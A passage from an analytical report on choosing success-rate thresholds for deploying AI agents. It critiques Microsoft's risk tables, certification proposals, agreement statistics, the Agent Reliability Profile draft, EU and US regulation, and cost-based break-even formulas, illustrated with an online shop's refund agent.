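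| High-risk, regulated or financial; decisions are consequential | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Safety-critical; health, legal or financial advice with little oversight | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Microsoft calls these figures "sample starting points, not universal standards." It recommends a higher threshold when failures do more harm, people use the function often, no human can step in, or the users are outside the company. These are sensible reasons to require 95% of some agents and 90% of others, but they do not explain why a medium-risk agent needs 95% rather than 93% or 99%.

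A second table gives a worked example for a medium-risk support agent. A score below 95% on safety and personal data blocks release, and the table's reason is that "any safety failure is high-risk". Yet an agent can score 95% and still fail one safety case in 20. If the test cases resembled ordinary requests, a shop that handles 2,000 requests a month would have about 100 safety failures among them. If the test cases were deliberately hostile, the number would be lower, but the shop could not tell from the score how much lower.

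A company's choice of category can also decide the result. The refund agent is medium-risk because it serves outside customers and its errors are mostly recoverable, but its financial decisions could make it high-risk. With 96% on safety, 88% on core business and 80% on capabilities, it would pass as medium-risk but fail every requirement as high-risk. The two tables are also slightly inconsistent, since the first accepts 75% on capabilities for a medium-risk agent, while the second blocks one that scores below 85% on using its tools.

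Microsoft's safety thresholds for the three higher levels of risk are only 1 to 3 points apart, even though it regards a variation of up to 5% between runs as normal when a language model does the grading. Averaging at least three runs, as Microsoft recommends, reduces this variation, but in a set of fewer than 30 cases, a single case still moves the score by more than 3 points.

Microsoft gives no evidence of how agents that met these levels performed afterwards. This is a smaller fault than in IBM's case, because Microsoft tells companies to set their own levels. Companies may still copy the table and ignore that advice.

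### Approval at 95%

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate for agents in regulated industries such as banking and health care. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules, and a language model judges the agent's responses. The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes:

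- 95% or more: approved
- 80% to just under 95%: conditional, so a person must authorise deployment
- under 80%: rejected

At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly in a trial but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The bank, not the software's supplier, is legally liable for a missed match. The agent's pass rate of about 93% would earn a conditional verdict instead of a rejection, because the formula gives a missed sanctions match the same weight as any other failed scenario.

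Tuan and Sanyal describe the two levels as "illustrative engineering parameters" that they have not yet calibrated against incidents in real use. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. They also say the pass mark should rise with the agent's autonomy, but give only one pair of numbers. Tuan founded the company whose platform uses these levels.

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot tested the scenarios rather than the thresholds, and its results suggest the scenarios are the larger problem. The certificate is supposed to require tests for at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the generated scenarios covered only 48.3% of a 125-item checklist on average. When Tuan and Sanyal planted faults in agents, these scenarios caught 40% of them, while scenarios written by other models caught 51% and 56%. An agent could pass every scenario and still break rules that nobody had tested, so raising the mark from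 95% to 99% would do little to help the bank.

Similar scales have appeared elsewhere. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) rates medical AI models as ready for production at 80 points and as conditional from 65. It justifies the 80-point mark on the grounds that a model with almost no resistance to one type of attack that accounts for 35% of the score cannot reach it. But such a model could score at most about 65, so any mark comfortably above 65 would also exclude it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) examines whether agents with lower scores on its readiness index fail more often on unseen test cases. This is better evidence, although these cases also come from a test program and not from real use.

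### Agreement levels borrowed from behavioural science

Some thresholds apply to the graders instead of the agent. Two graders will often agree by luck, especially if most runs pass, so researchers correct for this. The best-known measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it works for any number of graders and for other types of score. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch published a scale that labels a kappa above 0.21 "fair", above 0.41 "moderate" and above 0.61 "substantial". AI researchers have adopted these labels. For example, when Patel, Zhou and colleagues checked AssetOpsBench's grading, they described values of 0.62 to 0.79 as substantial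 agreement.

Caban (2026) objects in *Measurement Without Validity* that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI graders. Caban calls using it to decide whether such a grader is acceptable "a category error".

A fixed level of kappa does not correspond to a fixed rate of grading errors, which is what the shop cares about. Suppose two graders disagree on 10% of the refund agent's runs. If each passes half of the runs, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If the agent improves and each grader now passes 85% of the runs, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.61, although the graders still disagree on 10% of runs.

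Caban proposes other levels for alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 for grading used to decide on deployment. These are also partly borrowed from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, where Krippendorff recommended 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. Caban calls the 0.70 and 0.80 levels proposals and presents no evidence that decisions based on them turned out better.

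Caban also warns that the levels may become "compliance checkboxes", and the paper's own model shows how this could happen. In that model, a test's validity is at most the product of three values between 0 and 1, for the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. The proposed minimum is 0.70 for simulated users and 0.80 for grading used to decide on deployment. A test that just meets both minimums has a product of 0.56 before the tasks are included. If more than about 11% of the tasks are invalid, the product drops below 0.50, and Caban advises against using scores from such a test for important decisions without independent validation. The formula is a rule of thumb, and 0.50 is another round number, but the example shows that a test can meet both minimums and still be poor.

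### The case for conventional thresholds

The main advantage of a conventional threshold is that it is quick to apply. Microsoft estimates that a team can judge its existing scores in 10 to 15 minutes. Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors takes longer and requires figures that a company may not have before it has used an agent.

A shared threshold also makes comparison easier. A buyer can hold every supplier to the same requirement, and a company can hold each new version of its agent to the requirement the last one met. This works only if every agent takes the same test, since an agent that scores 95% on easy cases may be worse than one that scores 80% on hard cases.

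Finally, a convention exists before the results do. A team that first sees a score of 83% may easily persuade itself that 80% was always enough. In Caban's paper, a convention weakened the author's own most striking finding, that about 80% of 55 papers on evaluation used an unsuitable agreement measure, reported one incompletely or gave none. When three AI models also classified the papers, the four raters' agreement on this judgement was only 0.55, below the conventional minimum of 0.67 that the paper uses. To avoid overstating the finding, Caban therefore reports a range of 60.7% to 84.4% and rests the argument on a simpler count, that 26 of the papers gave no chance-corrected measure at all.

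Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues likewise set several conditions for a planned study and promised to publish their position as refuted if the results don't meet them. One condition is a correlation below 0.85 between agents' ranks on familiar and new tasks in at least two of three tests. They already knew of the −0.13 from the competition when they published the 0.85 threshold, so only new data can test it fairly.

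Of these three advantages, only the low cost is specific to conventions. A company that bases a threshold on its own losses can also write it down before testing begins and apply it to every supplier. The argument for a convention is therefore strongest where errors cost the company little, because a more careful derivation would save little.

### Using a convention provisionally

A borrowed threshold is reasonable for a trial in which people check each result before it takes effect. If the threshold is too low, staff lose some time correcting the agent's errors, and the company learns what the consequences would have been. A borrowed threshold is not reasonable for an agent that acts alone and can do serious or irreversible harm, because the harm would come before the company had the data to correct the threshold.

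Suppose that the refund shop had not yet worked out what its errors cost. It could start with Microsoft's levels for a medium-risk agent, as long as it recorded what they were:

- **Requirement:** 95% on safety cases and 85% on refund decisions, averaged over three runs of the shop's own test
- **Source:** Microsoft's example for a medium-risk, customer-facing agent
- **Status:** convention, not checked against performance in use
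- **Losses to limit:** wrong payments and disclosure of customer data
- **Valid for:** a trial in which staff approve every refund
- **Expires:** after 500 requests or three months, whichever comes first

Because the number expires, the shop has to replace it once it has its own data. The shop should also avoid calling an agent that meets this requirement "deployment-ready", since the agent has qualified only for a supervised trial.

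## Stating what the agent must do before choosing a number

Before an organisation can replace a borrowed threshold with its own, it has to write a deployment claim, a testable statement of what the agent will do, on which tasks, with what permissions and under what supervision. A requirement of 97% means little until the claim defines the tasks and what counts as a success.

The refund agent is the example from here on. It handles 10,000 requests a month for an online shop. It may pay refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone, and it must never disclose one customer's data to another. The shop's claim could look like this:

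| Part of the claim | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Refund requests by chat or email for orders from the shop's own website, except orders paid with two cards and suspected fraud |
| Unit | One request, from the customer's first message to the final reply |
| Success | The right decision under the refund policy, the right amount to the original payment method, and a correct explanation; or a handover to staff where this claim requires one |
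| Permitted actions | Read the customer's own orders, pay up to $200, write to that customer, add notes to the order |
| Prohibited actions | Pay more than $200, pay to another card, change account details, disclose another customer's data |
| Autonomy | The agent acts alone up to the limit, and staff decide everything above it |
| Fallback | If the agent is unsure or a tool fails, it pays nothing and passes the case to staff with its notes |
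| Void after | A new model, harness or tool, a higher limit, a changed refund policy, or the loss of a safeguard |

The shop can check every entry against its logs and settings. The entries don't yet include a required success rate, because that rate depends on the consequences of failure.

### Tasks and successes

Excluding difficult tasks can raise a score without any change to the agent. Suppose an agent always fails on requests about orders paid with two cards, which make up 5% of the total, and handles 98% of the others correctly. Its success rate is 93.1% across all requests, but 98% if the two-card requests are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable, but customers will still send them, so the agent must recognise them and hand them over. The shop should also record what share of all requests the success rate covers. Otherwise a supplier could keep excluding difficult groups until almost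 any agent passed.

The success rate also depends on how the shop counts handovers. Suppose that in one month the agent resolves 8,200 requests correctly, passes 1,500 to staff and gets 300 wrong. Its success rate is 82% if handovers count as failures, 96.5% if they are left out, and 97% if they count as successes. The last definition would give a perfect score to an agent that handed over everything. Under the shop's claim, a handover counts as a success only when the claim requires one. If the agent should have resolved 400 of the 1,500 requests itself, its success rate falls from 97% to 93%.

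### How the unit changes the result

An agent might succeed on 97% of requests but disclose another customer's data in one request in 10,000. The table shows how often each kind of unit would have no failures, assuming 12 steps per request, a 30-day month and independent failures. The requests come from 8,000 customers, of whom 1,000 make three requests each and the rest make one.

| Unit | No mishandled request | No disclosure |
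|---|---|---|
| Step | 99.75% | 99.999% |
| Request | 97% | 99.99% |
| Customer | 96.3% | 99.99% |
| Day | 0.004% | 96.7% |
| Month | practically 0% | 36.8% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.75% reliability for this agent, even though the shop's manager would almost never see a day without a mistake. It makes sense to measure wrong refunds per request, since each one causes a separate loss. For disclosures, the shop mainly wants to know whether any will happen over a long period. An agent that avoids disclosures on 99.99% of requests would still make about 12 a year.

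The figures for days and months depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If a faulty price list caused all 300 mistakes on three days, the success rate per request would still be 97%, but 27 of the 30 days, or 90%, would have no mistakes. Staff who can correct ten mistakes a day may not be able to correct 100, so the shop may want a daily limit on mistakes as well as a threshold per request.

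### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for claims of this kind. It is a working draft, circulated for comment in September. Its authors come from the non-profit MLCommons, the software company Zendesk and several universities. Hsu used to head the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. A Profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, harness, tools and access rights. A vendor's test of the same product can serve as evidence but can't replace the Profile, because the buyer's settings determine what the agent can access.

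Each Profile fixes four things, which Hsu and colleagues call axes:

- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does without a person, and who takes over when it cannot continue
- **Operational design domain:** the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, an idea from automated driving
- **Action classes:** what the agent may and may not do, in twelve classes that run from reading data to creating other agents
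- **Control envelope:** the safeguards around the agent, such as payment caps, approval steps and logs

These cover most of the shop's claim, but the deployer still has to choose the unit to count and define success exactly when it plans the tests.

The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4, and a deployment with unspecified limits or fallback is marked U, for unprofiled. The last column shows how the tiers apply to the refund desk.

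| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | A person does the task throughout | Summarises an order |
| T1 | Carries out single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one reply on request |
| T2 | Works through several steps, with a person approving each material action | The person | Prepares refunds that staff approve |
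| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | The person, after a handover | Pays up to $200 and hands over the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Decides every case and stops payments if something fails |

The tier depends on what people actually do. If staff approve refunds without reading them, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3 even if its settings require approval. To check whether staff are really reviewing proposals, they suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest inserting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. This matters for a supervised trial like the one the shop might run under Microsoft's levels, because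 one employee who approved all 333 requests of an average day in eight hours would have less than 90 seconds for each.

Hsu and colleagues order the action classes mainly by how hard an action is to undo. Drafting a reply is fully reversible, but moving funds is irreversible, so even a small refund belongs in the same class as a wire transfer. If the shop held each refund for a day before paying it, it could argue for the lower class that covers transactions it can still cancel. Redesigning the job can therefore reduce the harm from an error without improving the agent.

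### Floors without numbers

A Profile also contains floors, or hard gates, which are pass-or-fail conditions that block deployment if the agent fails them, whatever its other scores. Nobody may issue a Profile for an agent that fails a safety floor. The deployer has to set the floors before the test runs begin.

The draft gives no numerical values for the floors. Its two worked examples are a coding agent and an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. Some of their floors are absolute, such as no attempt at a prohibited action and no invented facts in a drafted report. Another requires the agent to recognise cases outside its domain at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but the draft doesn't state the threshold or explain how to derive it.

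Even the absolute floors, such as "no invented facts," become stricter as the number of test runs increases, and that number is unstated. An agent that invents facts in 1% of its reports has a 60.5% chance of inventing none in 50 test runs, but only a 0.004% chance in 1,000. Hsu and colleagues list the right number of repetitions among their open questions.

This is partly deliberate, because the format has to suit many kinds of agent and the draft leaves the choice of safeguards to each institution and its regulators. Software engineering also lacks a widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and practitioners set acceptable failure thresholds by judgment, project by project, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). Two banks could therefore issue Profiles with identical axes and very different floors, and a reader would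 have to compare the floors before treating the agents as equally safe.

### Evidence and expiry

Hsu and colleagues separate the content of a claim from the strength of the evidence for it:

| Level | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent |
| 2, validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment |
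| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests |

Each axis has its own level, and the lowest one becomes the headline level. If the shop tested its agent's actions and safeguards but took the autonomy tier from a policy document, the whole Profile would count as Level 1. Results from a shared benchmark appear separately and do not raise the level, so a high score cannot make up for missing tests in the shop's own systems. This is because a standard test environment makes agents comparable but differs from the place where each one works.

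The Profiles in both worked examples expire after one month, or earlier if the model, tools or safeguards change materially. A Profile ordinarily becomes void when the agent moves into a new domain, gains a more consequential class of action or loses a critical safeguard, or when a change of model or harness could alter the behaviour the institution tested. In one example, a vendor ships a new model version for a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. Hsu and colleagues have not settled which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

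Monthly renewal would be a heavy burden for a company with thousands of agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. For such cases, the draft proposes a Profile for the platform, which limits what any agent on it can do. The individual agents then rely on the platform's safeguards, and their own Profiles can come largely from the platform's records. However, a breach of that limit voids every Profile that depends on it.

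The proposal is still untested. Hsu and colleagues do not yet know whether two reviewers would assign the same agent to the same tier, or which measures in a Profile best predict real incidents. They also acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. For now the format is most useful as a checklist for finding missing parts of a claim, such as an undefined fallback.

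### The EU's requirement for thresholds

In the European Union, some organisations will have a legal duty to define thresholds in advance. Article 9(8) of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose".

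The words "prior defined" rule out choosing the number after seeing the scores. A threshold that follows the best benchmark score is also hard to reconcile with the link to the intended purpose. But the article sets no values. Paragraph 5 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges this or by what standard.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time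 to publish standards on how to comply. Once those standards appear in the Official Journal, providers that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop also let it assess whether customers may buy on credit, it could count as high-risk, even with the same model and harness.

### American guidance

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the work of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Hsu and colleagues find no metric, threshold or benchmark in it, so an organisation can follow the framework without knowing how reliable its agent is. They find a similar gap in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate under it covers the organisation's management system, not the behaviour of any particular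 agent. If a supplier offers the shop such a certificate, the shop still needs test results for the refund agent.

American bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is in a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under the same footnote, banks are to use their own risk management to choose controls for such tools. The guidance is not enforceable, and even for the statistical models it covers, it refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself.

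The OCC has since addressed agents separately in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's first component, which is close to a deployment claim. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what an agent should and should not do, who may use it, what data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Banks may also adjust metrics and thresholds to the consequences of each use, the agent's autonomy and how much its results normally vary.

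This framework is not binding either. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the framework describes four illustrative levels of risk but sets no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls for each. It is still useful outside banking because it emphasises consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the refund agent needs a stricter requirement than a more advanced assistant that only summarises complaints.

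The framework also supports stating in the claim what would void it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or modifications by suppliers. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three American agencies were already asking banks what limits they place on their agents, how they approve and monitor the agents' actions, and how they can shut the systems down.

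## Deriving the required success rate from the cost of failure

The refund shop's deployment claim still lacks a required success rate. The shop can derive one from three amounts of money, each estimated per request:

- b, the value of a request that the agent handles correctly
- l, the loss from a request that it mishandles
- v, the average value of a request under the present process, after wages and errors

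An agent that succeeds with probability p is worth pb − (1 − p)l per request on average. It is worth using if this exceeds v:

- pb − (1 − p)l > v
- p(b + l) > v + l
- p > (v + l) / (b + l)

The right-hand side of the last line is the break-even rate. Suppose a correctly handled request is worth $6 to the shop, a mishandled one costs it $54 in wrong payments, repairs and lost customers, and the current process yields $3 per request. The agent then needs a success rate above (3 + 54) / (6 + 54), or 95%.

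Another company wants to use the same agent to pay suppliers' invoices. There b and v are also $6 and $3, but a mistake costs $594, so the break-even rate is 597/600, or 99.5%. If the agent succeeds in 97% of cases in both jobs, that is good enough for refunds, where it earns $4.20 per request on average compared with the present $3, but far too low for invoices, where it loses an average of $12 each.

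The highest failure rate the shop can accept is (b − v) / (b + l), which here is 3/60, or 5%. If the present process already yields as much as a perfect agent would, this rate is zero, and no score justifies a change.

Doctors have reasoned this way since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the break-even formula with v = 0. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a version for single decisions by a language model, under which the model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a wrong action).

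### Converting rates into counts

At 95% success, the agent mishandles 500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, or about 17 a day. Those failures cost $27,000, while the other 9,500 requests earn $57,000. That leaves the shop with $30,000 a month, the same as before.

The break-even rate does not depend on volume as long as every failure costs the same. Often the cost per failure rises with the number of failures, because staff can fix only so many in a day and customers who wait longer are more likely to leave. The shop should therefore compare the number of failures with what its staff can handle, and raise l if there are too many.

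Counts also make published targets easier to judge. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes developers who accept a customer support agent if fewer than 5% of the reviewed conversation segments contain a critical error. In 10,000 segments, that allows almost 500 with a critical error. With the refund shop's values, that rate would be acceptable only if each critical error cost no more than about $54.

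### Several kinds of failure

The $54 is an average over very different failures. The checks that Rabanser and colleagues used for customer service cover wrong refund amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions granted after an emotional appeal, among others. If failures of kind i occur at rate qᵢ and cost lᵢ, the agent is worth using when:

- Σ qᵢ(b + lᵢ) < b − v

Each failure costs the shop lᵢ plus the b it would have earned from a success. The right-hand side is the most that failures may cost per request, which is $3 for the shop.

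| Kind of failure | lᵢ | b + lᵢ | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund wrongly refused | $14 | $20 | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong amount paid | $74 | $80 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Identity check skipped | $234 | $240 | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Success rate** | | | 96% | 94% |
| **Cost of failures per request** | | | $4.20 | $2.12 |

Agent A should be rejected despite a success rate above 95%, while agent B passes with a rate below 95%. The 95% threshold applies only if an agent's failures cost $54 on average, as they do when 60% are wrong refusals, 30% are wrong amounts and 10% are skipped checks. The table leaves out disclosures of customer data because severe failures need their own limit, so that routine successes cannot offset them.

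### Tasks with several steps

If a request takes n steps and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole request succeeds with probability sⁿ. To reach 95% over 12 steps, the refund agent needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/12), or 99.57%, on each step. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes only 88.6% of 12-step requests.

This calculation assumes that a step's chance of success does not depend on how earlier steps went, and that errors are not corrected later. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the individual tasks. The calculation therefore predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all models, excluding chains with suspect tasks, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Part of the gap arises because the grading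 checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depends on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early steps in an environment probably tends to handle the later ones.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent, and attributes this to correlated errors. Correlation alone should make reliability fall more slowly, because it concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. A more likely cause is that steps in long tasks are harder, or that one error raises the chance of another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, although difficult tasks may explain some of that difference.

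A model with invented rates shows how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, about 5% of 100-step runs end with no uncorrected error. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed such a task by correcting errors at each step. Without correction, even a 50% chance of finishing a million-step task would require fewer than one error in 1.5 million steps.

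Success on short tasks is also a poor guide to success on long ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), in favour of a risk that falls as the task goes on. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give twentyfold different estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

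Zhao (2026) then showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we cannot tell from such curves whether the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. The shop should therefore measure success on whole requests like its own and use the step formula only as a rough guide to where the agent needs to improve.

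### Comparison with the people now doing the work

The value of the present process, v, depends on how accurate the staff are. If they handle 98% of requests correctly, their mistakes cost as much as the agent's, and wages come to $1.80 per request, then v is 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 54 − 1.80, or $3. The agent's running costs are small enough to ignore here.

At the break-even rate, the agent is less accurate than the staff and mishandles 500 requests a month instead of 200. The 300 extra failures cost $60 each, which uses up the $18,000 saved in wages. With w for the wages saved per request, the break-even rate can also be written as:

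- break-even rate = staff success rate − w / (b + l) = 98% − 1.80/60 = 95%

The invoice company can accept only a much smaller drop in accuracy. If it pays the same wages, its v of $3 implies that staff get 99.8% of invoices right, and the agent can be at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate.

Medical researchers call such an allowance a non-inferiority margin, and use it when a new treatment doesn't have to beat the existing one but must not be much worse. According to the US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), researchers fix the margin before the trial. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new treatment is, and accept it only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

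A small trial may miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference is not enough. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for agents. All three model families tested met a 2-point margin on the observed difference alone, but the confidence interval for one of them, Kimi, still allowed a loss of 5 points, so its non-inferiority was not established.

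### Justifying the margin

The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows how a margin can be justified. Earlier trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. A margin above 2.1 points could have admitted a drug no better than a placebo. The evaluators judged on clinical grounds that a new drug must keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so they set the margin at 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths above this margin compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

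Keeping half of the benefit is still a convention. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that keeping a fraction of the benefit is not in itself a clinical justification, because losing half of a large benefit may be unacceptable. It also rejects an arbitrary margin chosen only because a trial of feasible size can meet it.

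Some studies of agents base the margin on measurement noise instead. *Operon-S1* (2026) sets it at 1.25 times the standard deviation of the baseline's score across five rounds, and *ETA* (2026) uses the largest difference among comparisons that should show none. These margins help researchers detect a change in a system, but they are unsuitable for deployment because a noisier test would let a worse agent pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) comes closer to what the shop needs. It fixes a margin of 2 points in advance and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review.

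### The danger of a weak comparator

If an existing treatment does not work, showing that a new one is almost as good does not show that the new one works. Comparing an agent with people likewise depends on how well those people perform. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), people using unfamiliar business software completed 97.9% of simple tasks but only 61.2% of complex ones. The study treats 61.2% as a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. However, that figure reflects what beginners can do, and a company whose experienced staff complete 95% of such tasks would be worse off accepting an agent that completes 61%.

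Standards can also slip gradually. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the one that the next treatment is compared with. If the shop let each new agent be 3 points worse than the last, its success rate could fall from 98% to 95%, 92% and then 89%, even though every agent passed its test. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine trials, recommends tying margins to the original placebo-controlled results. The shop would similarly always measure the margin from the staff's 98%.

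Careless testing hides a real benefit in most trials, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a real loss. If the shop tested only easy requests, for example, the agent and the staff would both score close to 100%, even if the agent were worse at hard ones. The shop can check for this by also testing an agent it knows to be bad, because if that agent passes, the test is too easy.

### What recent comparisons with people found

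Few agent benchmarks also test people working without AI, and the results of those that do depend heavily on the job. People completed 82.62% of the long, repetitive computer tasks in *OS-Marathon* (2026), while the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 11.53%. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found success rates 32.5–49.5% lower for agents than for people across several occupations, but it tested models that are now old.

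*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with skilled people at working out what two programs do without their source code. Each analysis was scored from 0 to 7, and the study allowed a margin of one point below a group of top human performers. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were within that margin on both programs. A security team using the same margin, a seventh of the scale, would need to decide whether it could accept missing up to one more finding per program, on average, than the top human group.

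The closest comparison for the refund shop is a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that when the agent handled a chat without human intervention, customers were about as likely to come back with the problem as after a chat with a person, but gave lower ratings, which the paper attributes to communication style. A shop that counted only solved problems would miss this loss, so it should include lost goodwill in its estimates of value. The study found no significant difference in repeat contacts, but that does not establish that the rates were equal, and chats that needed no intervention may have been easier.

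An agent should be compared with whatever the organisation would otherwise use, which may already include AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each agent-building task and could use an AI coding assistant. The automated builder did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) sets a stricter test for teams of people and agents, requiring the team to beat both the people alone and the agent alone.

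### The objection that nobody knows the costs

Estimates of l can be very uncertain. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, estimate it for a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. They report about $1,000, but their figures give $333. That discrepancy changes the acceptable failure rate almost threefold. The problem also remains unsolved in medicine, where *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how to determine treatment thresholds, despite repeated attempts.

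Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of values, because the best choice often stays the same. The refund shop can do this for each of its estimates, with v recalculated each time because staff errors also cost more when l is higher:

| Estimate | Range | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $24 to $174 | 92% to 97% |
| Staff success rate | 96% to 99% | 93% to 96% |
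| Wages saved per request | $2.40 to $1.20 | 94% to 96% |
| All three together | most lenient to most cautious | 88% to 98.3% |

Under every combination of estimates, an agent that succeeds in 99% of requests passes and one that succeeds in 85% fails. Between those rates, the decision depends on the estimates, most of all on the loss per failure. The shop should therefore focus on improving that estimate, for example by tracing what 100 past mistakes cost. Until then, it requires 97%, the rate for the highest plausible loss.

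Ranges do not help if the loss has no known upper limit. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that the benefits of automation build gradually, while failures such as a deleted database are sudden and hard to reverse, so their possible cost seems unbounded. The shop's $200 payment limit caps the direct loss from one refund, but nothing caps the cost of a data leak. The shop also has no past cases to trace for a kind of failure that has never happened.

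### The objection that others bear the harm

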